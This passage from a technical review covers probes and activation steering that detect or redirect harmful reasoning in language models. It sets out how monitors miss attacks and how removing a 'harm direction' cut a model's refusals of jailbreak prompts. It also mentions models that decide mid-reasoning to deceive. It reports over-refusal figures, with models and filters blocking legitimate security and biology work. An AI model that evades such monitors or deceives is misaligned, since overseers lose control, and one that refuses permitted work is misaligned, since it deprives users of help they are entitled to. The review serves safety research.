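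An exchange might have just three averaged scores, −3, −3 and 3 (also invented). The softmax gives the last score more than 99% of the weight. The next table shows the probe's loss on this exchange under each label.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights penalize the probe for scoring the harmless beginning as harmless, while softmax weights hardly do. The probe can't avoid the loss by giving every token a low score. If all three scores were −3, the weights would be equal and the loss would be 3.05. If the exchange is harmless, the late peak adds about three times as much to the loss as it would with equal weights. This is deliberate, because a single false alarm blocks the rest of a reply. Weighting tokens by the absolute value of their scores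 wouldn't work, since it would again penalize the probe for confidently and correctly scoring the opening as harmless.

This loss suits a filter that stops harmful replies. It suits a cognitive firewall less well because it hardly rewards the probe for being right early. A probe that recognises the harm in the last sentence can do about as well in training as one that recognises it in the first.

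Live traffic gets a slightly different average. A 16-token window requires the software to store the last 16 scores, so the deployed system keeps a running average that needs only one stored number:

new average = *k* × latest score + (1 − *k*) × old average

The larger *k* is, the more the latest score counts. Cunningham and colleagues didn't try the running average in training, because the window already worked well and was easy to implement.

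To test these choices, they trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and ran them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data included no exchanges from these people. They set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers, and more succeeded against every probe that read fewer. Training with either averaging or the softmax loss let fewer attacks through than training with neither, and training with both let the fewest through.

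The 1.4% may understate the share of attacks that got through, because an attack counted as stopped if the probe fired at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared. Training the probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges worked as well as training it on all of them.

The label limits what such a probe can learn about intentions. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the exchange is labelled 1 whether the model misread the question or meant harm. If a model quietly misleads its user about an accounting error, the exchange is labelled 0 because it doesn't involve weapons. A high score means that the activations resemble those from exchanges with weapons content. A probe for harmful intentions would need examples labelled for intention, and researchers have very few of those.

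### Learning from a handful of examples

Examples of ordinary behaviour are easy to collect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether thousands of them can make up for a shortage of bad examples.

A probe has thousands of weights, so with only three bad examples and three ordinary ones, a huge number of weightings will separate the two groups perfectly. Most of them will rely on something irrelevant, such as length or tone. Adding more ordinary examples rules out many of these. If some ordinary examples are long and some are curt, the probe can't use either trait to identify the bad ones.

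Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on Gemma-2-9b to identify spam among emails from the Enron company, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B to identify dishonest answers in MASK, the honesty benchmark that Smith and colleagues criticised. They trained each probe once with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and once with the same positives and many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five best probe designs. Recall here is the share of positives that a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

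| Task | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam, not used in training | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam, not used in training | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives helped most when positives were scarce, as they would be for developers who had caught a model scheming only two or three times. But when the probes moved from emails to text messages, the benefit mostly disappeared and recall fell slightly. The results therefore don't fully support the paper's title, because a firewall would face the same kind of change. The next misaligned plan is unlikely to look much like the last one.

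They also had GPT-4o mini write extra spam. Doubling the number of positives with this synthetic spam helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, probably because the probes had started to detect GPT-4o mini's style. Generating examples of real misalignment would be harder still, since the misaligned system might be the only one able to write convincing ones. Probes on larger Qwen3 models generally needed fewer positives, though the trend wasn't smooth.

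Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a modern model. Honesty is closer to what a firewall needs, but the probes rely on MASK's labels, some of which mark role-play as lying.

### Reading the prompt and reading the reasoning

Even with perfect labels, a probe can only classify the activations it is given, and many studies use activations from before the model has begun to reason. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) find the direction in each layer that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then measure how far the activations for the prompt's last token point that way. The measurement tends to rise steadily from layer to layer for harmful prompts, but stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. Their detector, HERALD, summarises this curve in seven numbers, such as how steadily it rises and at which layer it first gets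 high, and a tiny neural network uses them to classify the prompt.

The shape of the curve helped only a little. On OLMo2-7B, the model where HERALD did best, using the full curve instead of the last layer's value alone raised the average F1 from 87.8 to 89.3. The paper also claims that HERALD beat four separate safety classifiers on jailbreaks whichever model it ran on, but its results show this for only one model out of four.

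HERALD lost only about 1.3 points when Mohammad and Bayazıt ran it on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. The detector reads the prompt and finishes before the first token of reasoning appears, so they say this result isn't evidence that it can monitor reasoning. If a model reasoned from an innocent question to a harmful conclusion, HERALD would miss it. Mohammad and Bayazıt leave monitoring during the reasoning to future work.

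Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, read activations during reasoning, but only for the first few tokens. They used an 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 series and tried to predict whether its full output, both reasoning and answer, would be safe. On requests from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful prompts, a probe that read only the prompt had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.714 for one that read the third token of reasoning and 0.750 for one that read the fifth. On a second collection, based on SORRY-Bench, AUROC rose only from 0.659 to 0.675. The start of the reasoning therefore adds some information, but far too little to justify halting a model.

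They also ran a stricter check, using pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning that began from the same prompt. Because the prompt was identical within each pair, a probe on it scored 0.5, the same as guessing. A probe on the early reasoning scored 0.698. But a classifier that used only the length of the reasoning scored 0.826, and one that counted words in it scored 0.966. These two classifiers apparently used the full written reasoning, so they couldn't have given an early warning. But their scores show how much safe and unsafe traces in such collections differ in length and wording, and a probe can learn those differences instead of learning to detect danger. The test had only 46 pairs, so none of these figures is precise.

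### From reading activations to changing them

If a direction in the activations marks harmful requests, changing the activations along it might change what the model does. Mohammad and Bayazıt tested this with 200 jailbreak prompts that their models would normally refuse. When they removed the harm direction from the activations at the layer where it was rising fastest, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 94.5% to 61%. Removing it at an early or late layer lowered refusals by only about six percentage points. The model's refusals seem to depend on something along this direction, so a firewall might be able to increase them by strengthening it.

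One family of methods builds the change into the model. Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, retrain a model so that harmful text no longer produces the activations it used to. Cunningham and colleagues list this method, under the name short-circuiting, among those that fine-tune a model with losses on its internal states. The training compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self and uses two losses. The rerouting loss applies to harmful examples:

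*L*_reroute = max(0, cos(*h*_old, *h*_new))

Here *h*_old and *h*_new are the activations of the original and the retrained model on the same text, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. It is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and 0 when the directions are at right angles. Training pushes it towards 0, so that the model loses the internal states from which it would have continued the harmful text. The retention loss applies to harmless examples and is the distance between the two sets of activations:

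*L*_retain = ‖*h*_old − *h*_new‖

The retention loss preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. Training adds this loss to the rerouting loss and gradually shifts the emphasis from rerouting towards retention.

The effect of circuit breakers depends on which examples go into which set. If the retention set contains no defenders checking their own servers, the rerouting may damage the model's ability to help them, and no log will show that anything was blocked. Despite their name, circuit breakers are a form of training rather than a firewall. They have no detector or threshold at run time, and an operator can't turn them off for a vetted user without switching to another model.

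Conditional activation steering, or CAST, which Bruce Lee and colleagues presented in 2025, leaves the weights alone and comes much closer to a firewall. It uses one direction to decide whether to act and another to change the model's behaviour. The basic operation is

*h*_new = *h* + *g* · α · δ

where δ is the direction to add, α is the strength, and *g* is a gate that equals 1 if the activations meet the condition and 0 if they don't. When the gate is 0, the model carries on exactly as it would have done. When it is 1, CAST keeps adding the behaviour direction at several layers as the model writes. REACT uses the same formula but makes a single edit.

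### One edit near the start of the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much one small change could achieve, and when. In the main version of REACT, the 8-billion-parameter model writes its first three tokens of reasoning normally. The gate then reads the activations for the third token at layer 20. If the gate fires, the software adds the safety direction to those activations, and the model writes the rest without further intervention.

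To find the direction, they started with 170 pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning about the same prompts. They averaged the activations at the third token for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

δ = mean(*h*_safe) − mean(*h*_unsafe)

The first three tokens were identical in 123 of the pairs, so the difference came entirely from the other 47. Zhang and colleagues then refined the direction on 32 pairs so that adding it made the safe continuations more likely and the unsafe ones less likely. The refinement made little difference at full strength, but at half strength 79.61% of outputs were safe, compared with 36.14% for the simple average.

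They trained the gate separately, on 900 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They set its threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of held-out harmless prompts.

The main test used 273 prompts from StrongREJECT, 450 from the SORRY-Bench collection and 500 harmless instructions, with three runs of each. An output counted as safe only if Llama Guard 3 passed both the reasoning and the answer. Zhang and colleagues adapted CAST to the same model and data, so the CAST row doesn't show results for the original system.

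| Method | Safe, StrongREJECT | Safe, SORRY-Bench | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 29.06% | 47.48% | 5.33% | 91.96 |
| CAST, adapted | 65.08% | 70.00% | 5.47% | 91.80 |
| Gated edit at the end of the prompt | 71.31% | 69.85% | 5.47% | 91.80 |
| REACT without its gate | 82.05% | 75.11% | 10.67% | 87.35 |
| REACT | 82.05% | 74.96% | 5.40% | 91.86 |

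A single addition to the activations raised the share of fully safe outputs on StrongREJECT from 29.06% to 82.05%. One person judged 100 pairs of outputs from each collection of harmful prompts and found a similar improvement on StrongREJECT, from 33% to 87%, and a smaller one on SORRY-Bench, from 41% to 63%.

When the gate mistook a harmless request for a dangerous one, steering usually still let the model answer, whereas a system that halts the model would have blocked the reply. The gate fired on 70 of the 1,500 harmless outputs, yet refusals rose only from 80 to 81. Even when Zhang and colleagues edited every harmless request, about 89% still got an answer. However, the harmless instructions were short and mostly bland, with a median length of nine words. Nobody tested the gate on questions from pharmacists or network defenders, where false positives would probably be more common and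 do more harm.

The gate also detects harmful requests rather than dangerous reasoning, and REACT then changes the model's reasoning about those requests. The gate fired on every StrongREJECT prompt, including those the model would have handled safely by itself. A gate that read only the prompt worked about as well with the same edit, giving 78.75% safe outputs compared with 79.12% in that run, and it fired on fewer harmless requests (0.8% against 4.6%).

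SafeThink checks the written reasoning and inserts a corrective phrase. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of it produced 88.03% safe outputs on StrongREJECT, compared with 79.85% for REACT, and refused about as few harmless requests. Part of its lead may come from its monitor, Llama Guard 3, which also judged the results. SafeThink also needed 15,810 calls to that monitor for 3,669 requests, while REACT needed one simple calculation per request and at most one addition.

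### The best moment to change course

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate direction for each of the first five tokens. The edit worked very well at the second and third tokens but not at all at the fourth and fifth. To check whether the later edits failed because the model's response was already settled by the fourth token, they added the third token's direction, at the same strength, at each of the first nine tokens. The table shows the gain in safe outputs on StrongREJECT.

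| Token edited | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (percentage points) | 7.8 | 55.2 | 49.5 | 45.4 | 27.5 | 39.0 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 12.2 |

The fourth token was still a good place to intervene, and the earlier attempt there failed because the direction was poorly learned. Three new attempts to learn a direction at the fourth token gave gains of 28.6, −0.5 and 6.4 points, while three at the third token each gave about 49. If a developer tries one direction and sees no effect, a better-learned direction may still steer the model at that point.

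The gains decline after the sixth token, but the probes that predicted safety on the same prompts were still improving between the third token and the fifth. A firewall that waits for a more reliable detection may therefore make its edit less effective. It could instead read a later token, then discard a few tokens and edit at an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues tried this by reading the fifth token and returning to the third, but this method produced slightly fewer safe outputs than the ordinary gate and intervened on more harmless requests.

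### One changed word

An edit to the activations at the third token could affect later output in two ways. It could change the internal state that the model uses when it computes later tokens. Or it could change the next word, after which the model simply continues from different text.

Zhang and colleagues separated these routes in a further experiment, without the gate. They compared four versions of each output:

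- the model with no edit
- the model with the full edit
- the model with no edit, but with the next token replaced by the one the full edit would have produced
- the model with the edit, but with the next token forced to stay as it was

On StrongREJECT, the full edit raised the share of safe outputs by 50.67 points. Replacing only the token raised it by 49.57 points, while editing the activations but keeping the old token lowered it by 0.24 points. On SORRY-Bench, all three interventions raised the share, by 27.33, 26.81 and 0.74 points respectively. About 98% of the net gain at this position therefore came from changing a single token. In 272 direct token comparisons, the edit changed the next token 256 times, always from "I" to "the".

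Before the edit, the model usually began its reasoning with "Okay, so I", often followed by "'m". After the edit, it wrote "Okay, so the". The paper doesn't explain why this change has such a large effect. Perhaps "Okay, so I'm" leads into working on the task, while "Okay, so the" leads into describing the request, with something like "user is asking", which makes a refusal more natural. The refusals seem to be ones the model could already produce. In 77% of the StrongREJECT cases that the edit turned from unsafe to safe, the answer's opening words resembled the model's own unedited refusals more than the answers in the training pairs.

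Other openings had a large effect without any edit. When Zhang and colleagues made the model start with "First, let me think.", safe outputs on StrongREJECT rose from about 28% to 78%. Adding the edit at the best position after that opening raised the rate to 86%. They report no test of these openings on harmless requests, so using an opening alone may have drawbacks that nobody has measured.

The edit thus works mainly through the text. It changes an early word, and everything after that follows from the model reading its own reasoning, much as it does when SafeThink inserts a phrase. An operator who wanted only this result could change the word directly and leave the activations alone. That would also be easier to inspect, because the change would appear in the trace.

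Activation edits can also work without going through text. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude's activations changed its answer, although the model wrote neither word. But REACT provides no evidence that an edit of its kind can remove a plan that the model doesn't write down. With the next word held fixed, the edited activations had almost no effect on safety, and if a plan is hidden, the words would stay the same. The four-way comparison covers one direction, at one layer and one token of one model, so a stronger or repeated edit might behave differently.

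The gain also depends on the model. On StrongREJECT, the same method raised the share of safe outputs from 20% to 59% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and from 10% to 28% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same series. Qwen3-8B, which already gave safe outputs about 80% of the time, gained at most six percentage points, and lost nearly five when the edit was made at the fifth token. That was a single run, but it fits the idea that the edit mostly prompts weakly safeguarded models to use refusals they have already learned.

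All these prompts were openly harmful from the first line, which probably explains why the opening words mattered so much. Merrill and Srivastava's models had to choose whether to deceive, and they typically committed to a choice more than halfway through the reasoning. A single edit to the third token would come dozens of sentences too early for them, and REACT's direction had already lost most of its effect by the ninth token. A firewall against such a decision would have to read the activations throughout the trace and edit them when the decision was near. Neither REACT nor HERALD has tested a detector that could identify that point.

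## Setting the threshold and measuring the harmless reasoning blocked

Even a detector that could find the point where a model commits to deceiving someone would need a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous reasoning but also blocks more of the harmless reasoning.

### When danger is rare

Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 involve dangerous reasoning. The detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. The general formula is

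precision = *c* · *d* / (*c* · *d* + *f* · (1 − *d*))

where *d* is the share of exchanges that are dangerous, *c* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table changes one number at a time.

| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The detector catches every dangerous exchange | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
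| The false-positive rate is 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| One exchange in 1,000 is dangerous | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

Catching the last ten dangerous exchanges hardly improves precision. Developers can improve it much more by reducing false positives, or by using the filter only where dangerous exchanges are more common.

Whether 8% is too low depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a wrongful stop. In the first row, the filter stops about 11 harmless exchanges for each dangerous one. If stopping an exchange fully prevents the harm, the filter is worthwhile when a missed danger is more than 11 times as bad as a wrongful stop. Helping someone make a nerve agent is easily that bad, but flattering a user probably isn't.

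Some users can also have a much higher false-positive rate than the average. If 10,000 of the million exchanges come from biologists and security staff and all the false alarms fall on them, one in ten of their exchanges is blocked, even though the overall false-positive rate is still 0.1%.

### Checking one trace many times

A filter on reasoning checks the same trace again and again. If each check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless trace of 500 steps gets stopped at least once is

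1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. To stop only one harmless trace in 1,000, the detector could misfire on no more than about one step in 500,000.

Real errors are rarely independent, because neighbouring steps deal with the same subject in similar words. The average is half a false alarm per trace whether or not the errors are independent, but if false alarms come in runs of ten, only about 5% of traces contain any. Fewer users are then stopped, but if the detector is reacting to the subject, those who try again are likely to be stopped again, whereas with independent errors they would probably get through.

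Averaging 16 neighbouring scores, as Cunningham and colleagues do, would cut the random variation to a quarter if the errors were independent. Averaging helps little when a defender's trace discusses attacks throughout, because every score in it may be high.

A second check can remove more false alarms. Suppose a slower detector reviews each alarm and confirms one false alarm in 20. The chance of a wrongful stop over 500 steps then falls from 39% to about 2.5%. In the million exchanges, the false alarms fall from 1,000 to 50. If the slower detector also confirms 95% of the true alarms, about 63% of the remaining alarms are true.

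These figures assume that whatever misled the first detector doesn't also mislead the second. Two detectors trained on the same labels could easily share a mistake about defenders. Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, which flagged 0.05% of live queries for refusal, is partly protected against this because one detector reads activations and the other reads text.

### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks

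Kramár and colleagues describe in unusual detail how a developer can set a threshold. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They chose this field partly because attacks closely resemble defensive work and even ordinary coding.

They tested each detector on nine sets of prompts, which fall into three groups:

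- Ordinary traffic consisted of short coding requests and very long ones with whole collections of code attached, averaging more than 900,000 tokens.
- The hard negatives included short security questions, such as how intruders broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and conversations that looked like the start of an attack but never became one.
- The attacks included short requests, harmful requests placed among large amounts of code, conversations that turned malicious over several turns, and two sets of disguised requests.

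Security experts selected and labelled the short attacks and short hard negatives. The Equifax question is much like the student's question about the retailer, and a filter that worked by topic would block both.

To compare detectors on a single scale, the researchers combined the error rates with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. The published totals fit this formula:

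*E* = (50 · *F*_ordinary + 5 · *M* + 2 · *F*_hard) / 57

*F*_ordinary and *F*_hard are the average false-positive rates on ordinary traffic and hard negatives, and *M* is the average share of attacks missed. For the probe the researchers selected for further work, these were about 1.0%, 9.1% and 16.5%. The resulting error is about 2.6%.

One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. This may look careless about attacks, but attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, as in the first example, one point of false positives would block 10,000 of a million requests, while ten points of missed attacks would let ten more attacks through. Treating the two as equal means treating one missed attack as equivalent to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests. (The rate is invented, since the paper doesn't say how common attacks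 are.)

The weight of 2 for hard negatives is harder to defend in general. Kramár and colleagues consider it acceptable to flag these occasionally, and that may be right for a general assistant. But the same weight would be too low for a product sold to security teams, because most of their work would be hard negatives.

The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because too many attacks got through. They published both sets of results. The table shows the type of probe selected under each weight.

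| Error | Weight of 1 for missed attacks | Weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Long ordinary requests flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |

The higher weight roughly halved the number of short attacks missed and more than tripled the number of harmless requests flagged. Some of the difference could come from how the researchers chose each probe, because they trained it 100 times from different random starting points and used the same weights to pick the best copy.

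### Long inputs

The trade-off was most extreme on long inputs. The researchers compared different ways for a probe to turn many token scores into one decision, and also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate detector that reads the text.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless requests flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all scores | 99.13% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 6.18% |
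| Maximum-based probe | 0% | 82.14% | 6.04% | 38.14% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 2.04% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a whole input can hide a short attack. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 900,000 score −2, the mean is still about −2. Using the maximum score instead causes false alarms on long inputs, because each token is another chance for the probe to misfire. If a probe misfired independently on one harmless token in a million, it would flag about 59% of harmless inputs of 900,000 tokens. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the effect of an isolated misfire, and a short attack can still stand out.

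The researchers set every probe's threshold on short inputs, so the maximum-based probe's 82.14% also shows the risk of reusing a threshold at a different length. Reasoning traces vary greatly in length, so a threshold that works for 20-step traces may stop far too many 2,000-step traces.

On short hard negatives, the selected probe flagged less than half as many requests as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two missed the same share of short attacks. Both false-alarm rates are consistent with a set of 149 prompts, which would mean 10 false alarms for the probe and 21 for Flash, and the size of the gap would be uncertain with so few prompts. Flash still had the lower weighted error, mainly because it missed fewer of the attacks that developed over several turns or were disguised.

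Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The probe classified the clear cases at both ends of its scale and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

Kramár and colleagues tested only inputs and say they didn't study whether a detector could flag an output partway through. A developer of a cognitive firewall can use their method but not their numbers. The hard negatives would have to be reasoning traces, such as the defender's, and the developer would have to count how many the filter stops at any point.

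### How many harmless cases a test needs

An over-refusal set, such as XSTest, contains requests that a system should answer. To test a firewall, researchers run the model on such a set with the filter on and off, and count the requests that get an answer only when the filter is off. Without the unfiltered run, they would attribute the model's own refusals to the filter.

Small test sets can't show that an error rate is very low. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens genome-engineering plans written by AI agents. The system refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but the 95% upper confidence limit on its true refusal rate for such plans is 1.03%, so the result doesn't quite establish a rate below 1%. When a test of *n* independent harmless cases produces no false positives, this limit is about 3/*n*. Showing a false-positive rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless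 cases with no false positives, and showing one below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

The cases must also differ from one another. The 288 plans came from fixed templates filled in with different genes and cell types, so they hardly tested the effect of phrasing. *BioFirewall* acknowledges this and reports two phrasings outside the set that caused false refusals until the developers fixed the problem.

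Reasoning models add another source of variation because they can reason differently each time they get the same prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four open models and found that fixing the reasoning trace made the decision whether to refuse much more consistent. For some prompts, two opening sentences with similar meanings led to opposite outcomes. Running each prompt only once could therefore miss a false positive that occurs in three runs out of ten.

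### Scores that combine both kinds of mistake

A filter that stops nothing has no false positives, so researchers usually report results on harmless and harmful requests together. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* combines refusals of 500 everyday requests and of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT into an F1 score. This makes training methods easy to compare, but the score depends on the proportion of harmful requests in the test. With 500 harmless and 300 harmful requests, a system that refuses 10% of the harmless ones and 90% of the harmful ones has an F1 of about 0.87. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, more than 99.9% of the requests that system refused would be harmless.

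*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) scores models by Youden's *J*, the share of risky requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. *J* is 0 for a system that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. The benchmark has 47 sets of three protein-design requests, and each set applies the same task to a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use target. Of the 19 models tested, Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than its predecessors', and it refused the dual-use requests no more often than they did.

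*J* doesn't depend on the mix of requests, but it gives both error rates the same weight, which is wrong when harm is rare. A filter that catches 90% of dangerous exchanges and flags 10% of harmless ones has a *J* of 0.8. One that catches 60% and flags 0.1% has a *J* of about 0.6, but most developers would prefer it because it would block 1,000 harmless exchanges in the million instead of 100,000. Many of the dual-use requests in *RefusalBench* also describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step towards an antidote. A model may therefore get a high *J* partly by refusing to help with such research.

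A yes-or-no count also misses answers that are merely worse. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 leading models often answered dual-use requests but left out important parts. A firewall that redirects reasoning could easily produce more incomplete answers like these.

### Accuracy, length and time

Researchers can test whether a filter harms ordinary reasoning by running the same mathematics and science problems with the filter on and off. In such tests, losses ranged from almost nothing for SafeThink to about seven points for SFCoT.

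Comparing answers to each problem with and without the filter is more informative than comparing overall scores. If the filter makes 30 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers become right by chance, the score falls by only five. Researchers should therefore count the problems that the model solved without the filter but failed with it, and check how often the filter intervened in them. Running the unfiltered model twice shows how many answers change by chance.

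A good result on these tests is little evidence of how a model handles sensitive subjects. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) altered the refusals in a model's safety training to reduce false refusals, then tested it on general knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. The model's scores hardly changed. So the method did little harm to these abilities, but a developer who looked only at such scores would not notice a change in over-refusal.

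Accuracy also doesn't measure the extra reasoning that von Recum and colleagues' models needed to recover from changes. A test should record the length of the reasoning, the length of the answer and the waiting time separately. Longer reasoning suggests the model is having difficulty recovering, while a shorter answer may mean it is leaving things out. The delay in the slowest few per cent of requests matters more than the average delay, because most requests never trigger the filter.

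### Security and biology users

Recent tests of security and biology requests found far higher refusal rates than the averages that companies publish. The results show which users a badly set threshold would affect most, but not how a filter on reasoning would perform, because the tests measured refusals by the models themselves and by filters on requests and replies.

| Test | Harmless or routine requests refused | Risky requests refused |
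|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues, cyber defence | 12.2% overall, 43.8% for system hardening | Not tested |
| Wintermute and colleagues, biology tasks for agents | 7% to 74%, depending on the system | 1% to 62% |
| Marshall and colleagues, biology questions | Under 2% for most models, 23.7% for the worst | 5.6% to 96.4% |

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software and none of those about reading system logs. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. Those requests may have been riskier, but when the researchers removed the statement of permission from the same tasks, the rate fell to 13.7%.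 The three models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so the figures don't describe current products. The pattern is still a warning for anyone designing a filter that treats stated permission as a sign of innocence or guilt.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard in attached data. Nearly all the systems refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. One routine task involves designing molecules that bind to cobra venom, as an antivenom would, and its mention of a toxin could set off a filter. The AI companies' own filters caused most refusals. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4%. The researchers don't claim that a good system would accept every routine task.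 They chose tasks full of alarming words, so these rates are much higher than an average biologist would see.

They also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised somewhat more of the hidden hazards this way, between 14.5% and 19.6% compared with 13%, but GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks rose from 4% to 20%. A developer who adds a second model to review alarms should expect a similar trade-off, since a model asked to look for danger tends to find more of it in harmless work too.

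*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the dangerous questions (96.4%) but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its mistakes were concentrated in subjects close to the boundary between dangerous and harmless, and the researchers had deliberately included many such questions.

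A model can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two points. Nearly all of its July refusals came from a filter around the model, compared with none in May. Over the same period, the share of dangerous questions refused fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and 12 points for Grok 4.20. Measurements of these systems can go out of date within weeks, even when the model's name stays the same.

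New versions of a model can also refuse more harmless requests. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models descriptions of people from different social groups and counted how often the models refused harmless tasks. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less often than older ones, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model wrongly refused 13.18% of requests in a task about judging offensiveness. Developers therefore need to repeat these tests after each update and report results by profession, topic and the way users describe themselves.

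### Choosing the threshold

A developer could put these methods together as follows:

1. Estimate how common dangerous reasoning is. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges will contain only about one dangerous case if the rate is one in 10,000, so the estimate will be rough. Reviewers can find more cases by also sampling exchanges with high scores, provided they correct for this in the calculation.
2. Decide how bad each mistake is before looking at the results. The decision should cover a missed danger, a wrongful stop for an ordinary user and a wrongful stop for someone whose work resembles an attack.
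3. Set a ceiling on the share of harmless tasks that the filter may stop, with a separate ceiling for each group of users likely to trigger it.
4. Run the detector over complete harmless traces, as long and varied as those in real use, and record the highest averaged score in each. With 100,000 traces, a threshold just below the 100th-highest score stops 100 of them, or 0.1%. This allows for dependence between steps, because it counts stopped traces and makes no assumption about how the errors within a trace are related.
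5. Measure how much dangerous reasoning gets through at that threshold, and how early the filter catches the rest. If it misses too much, the developer needs a better detector or a second check. Lowering the threshold would break the ceiling.
6. Repeat the measurement on new data from different sources. Kramár and colleagues kept the data for choosing their thresholds separate from their test data, and made the two differ on purpose.
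7. Run the filter on live traffic without letting it intervene, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and have people review a sample of its alarms. Then switch it on and keep measuring.

A single threshold may not suit all users. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives vetted security workers more freedom, because a request to find flaws in code could come from its owner or an intruder. If only one in 100,000 exchanges from vetted users is dangerous, fewer than 1% of the alarms they trigger in the detector from the first example would be correct. A higher threshold would suit this group better, as long as the vetting works.

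Developers can also begin with a strict filter and loosen it later. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology classifier, so that people could use the model while the company worked on a more precise classifier. Until that is ready, the strict filter blocks more of users' harmless work.

### Responding to an alarm

The threshold also depends on what an alarm triggers. A second check that takes a few seconds does little damage, so a developer can set the threshold for it quite low. Ending a long task requires much stronger evidence.

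| Response | Cost if the alarm was false | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Second check | A short delay | Almost any first alarm |
| Redirecting the reasoning | Longer reasoning and perhaps a worse answer | A doubtful step that has had no effect outside the model |
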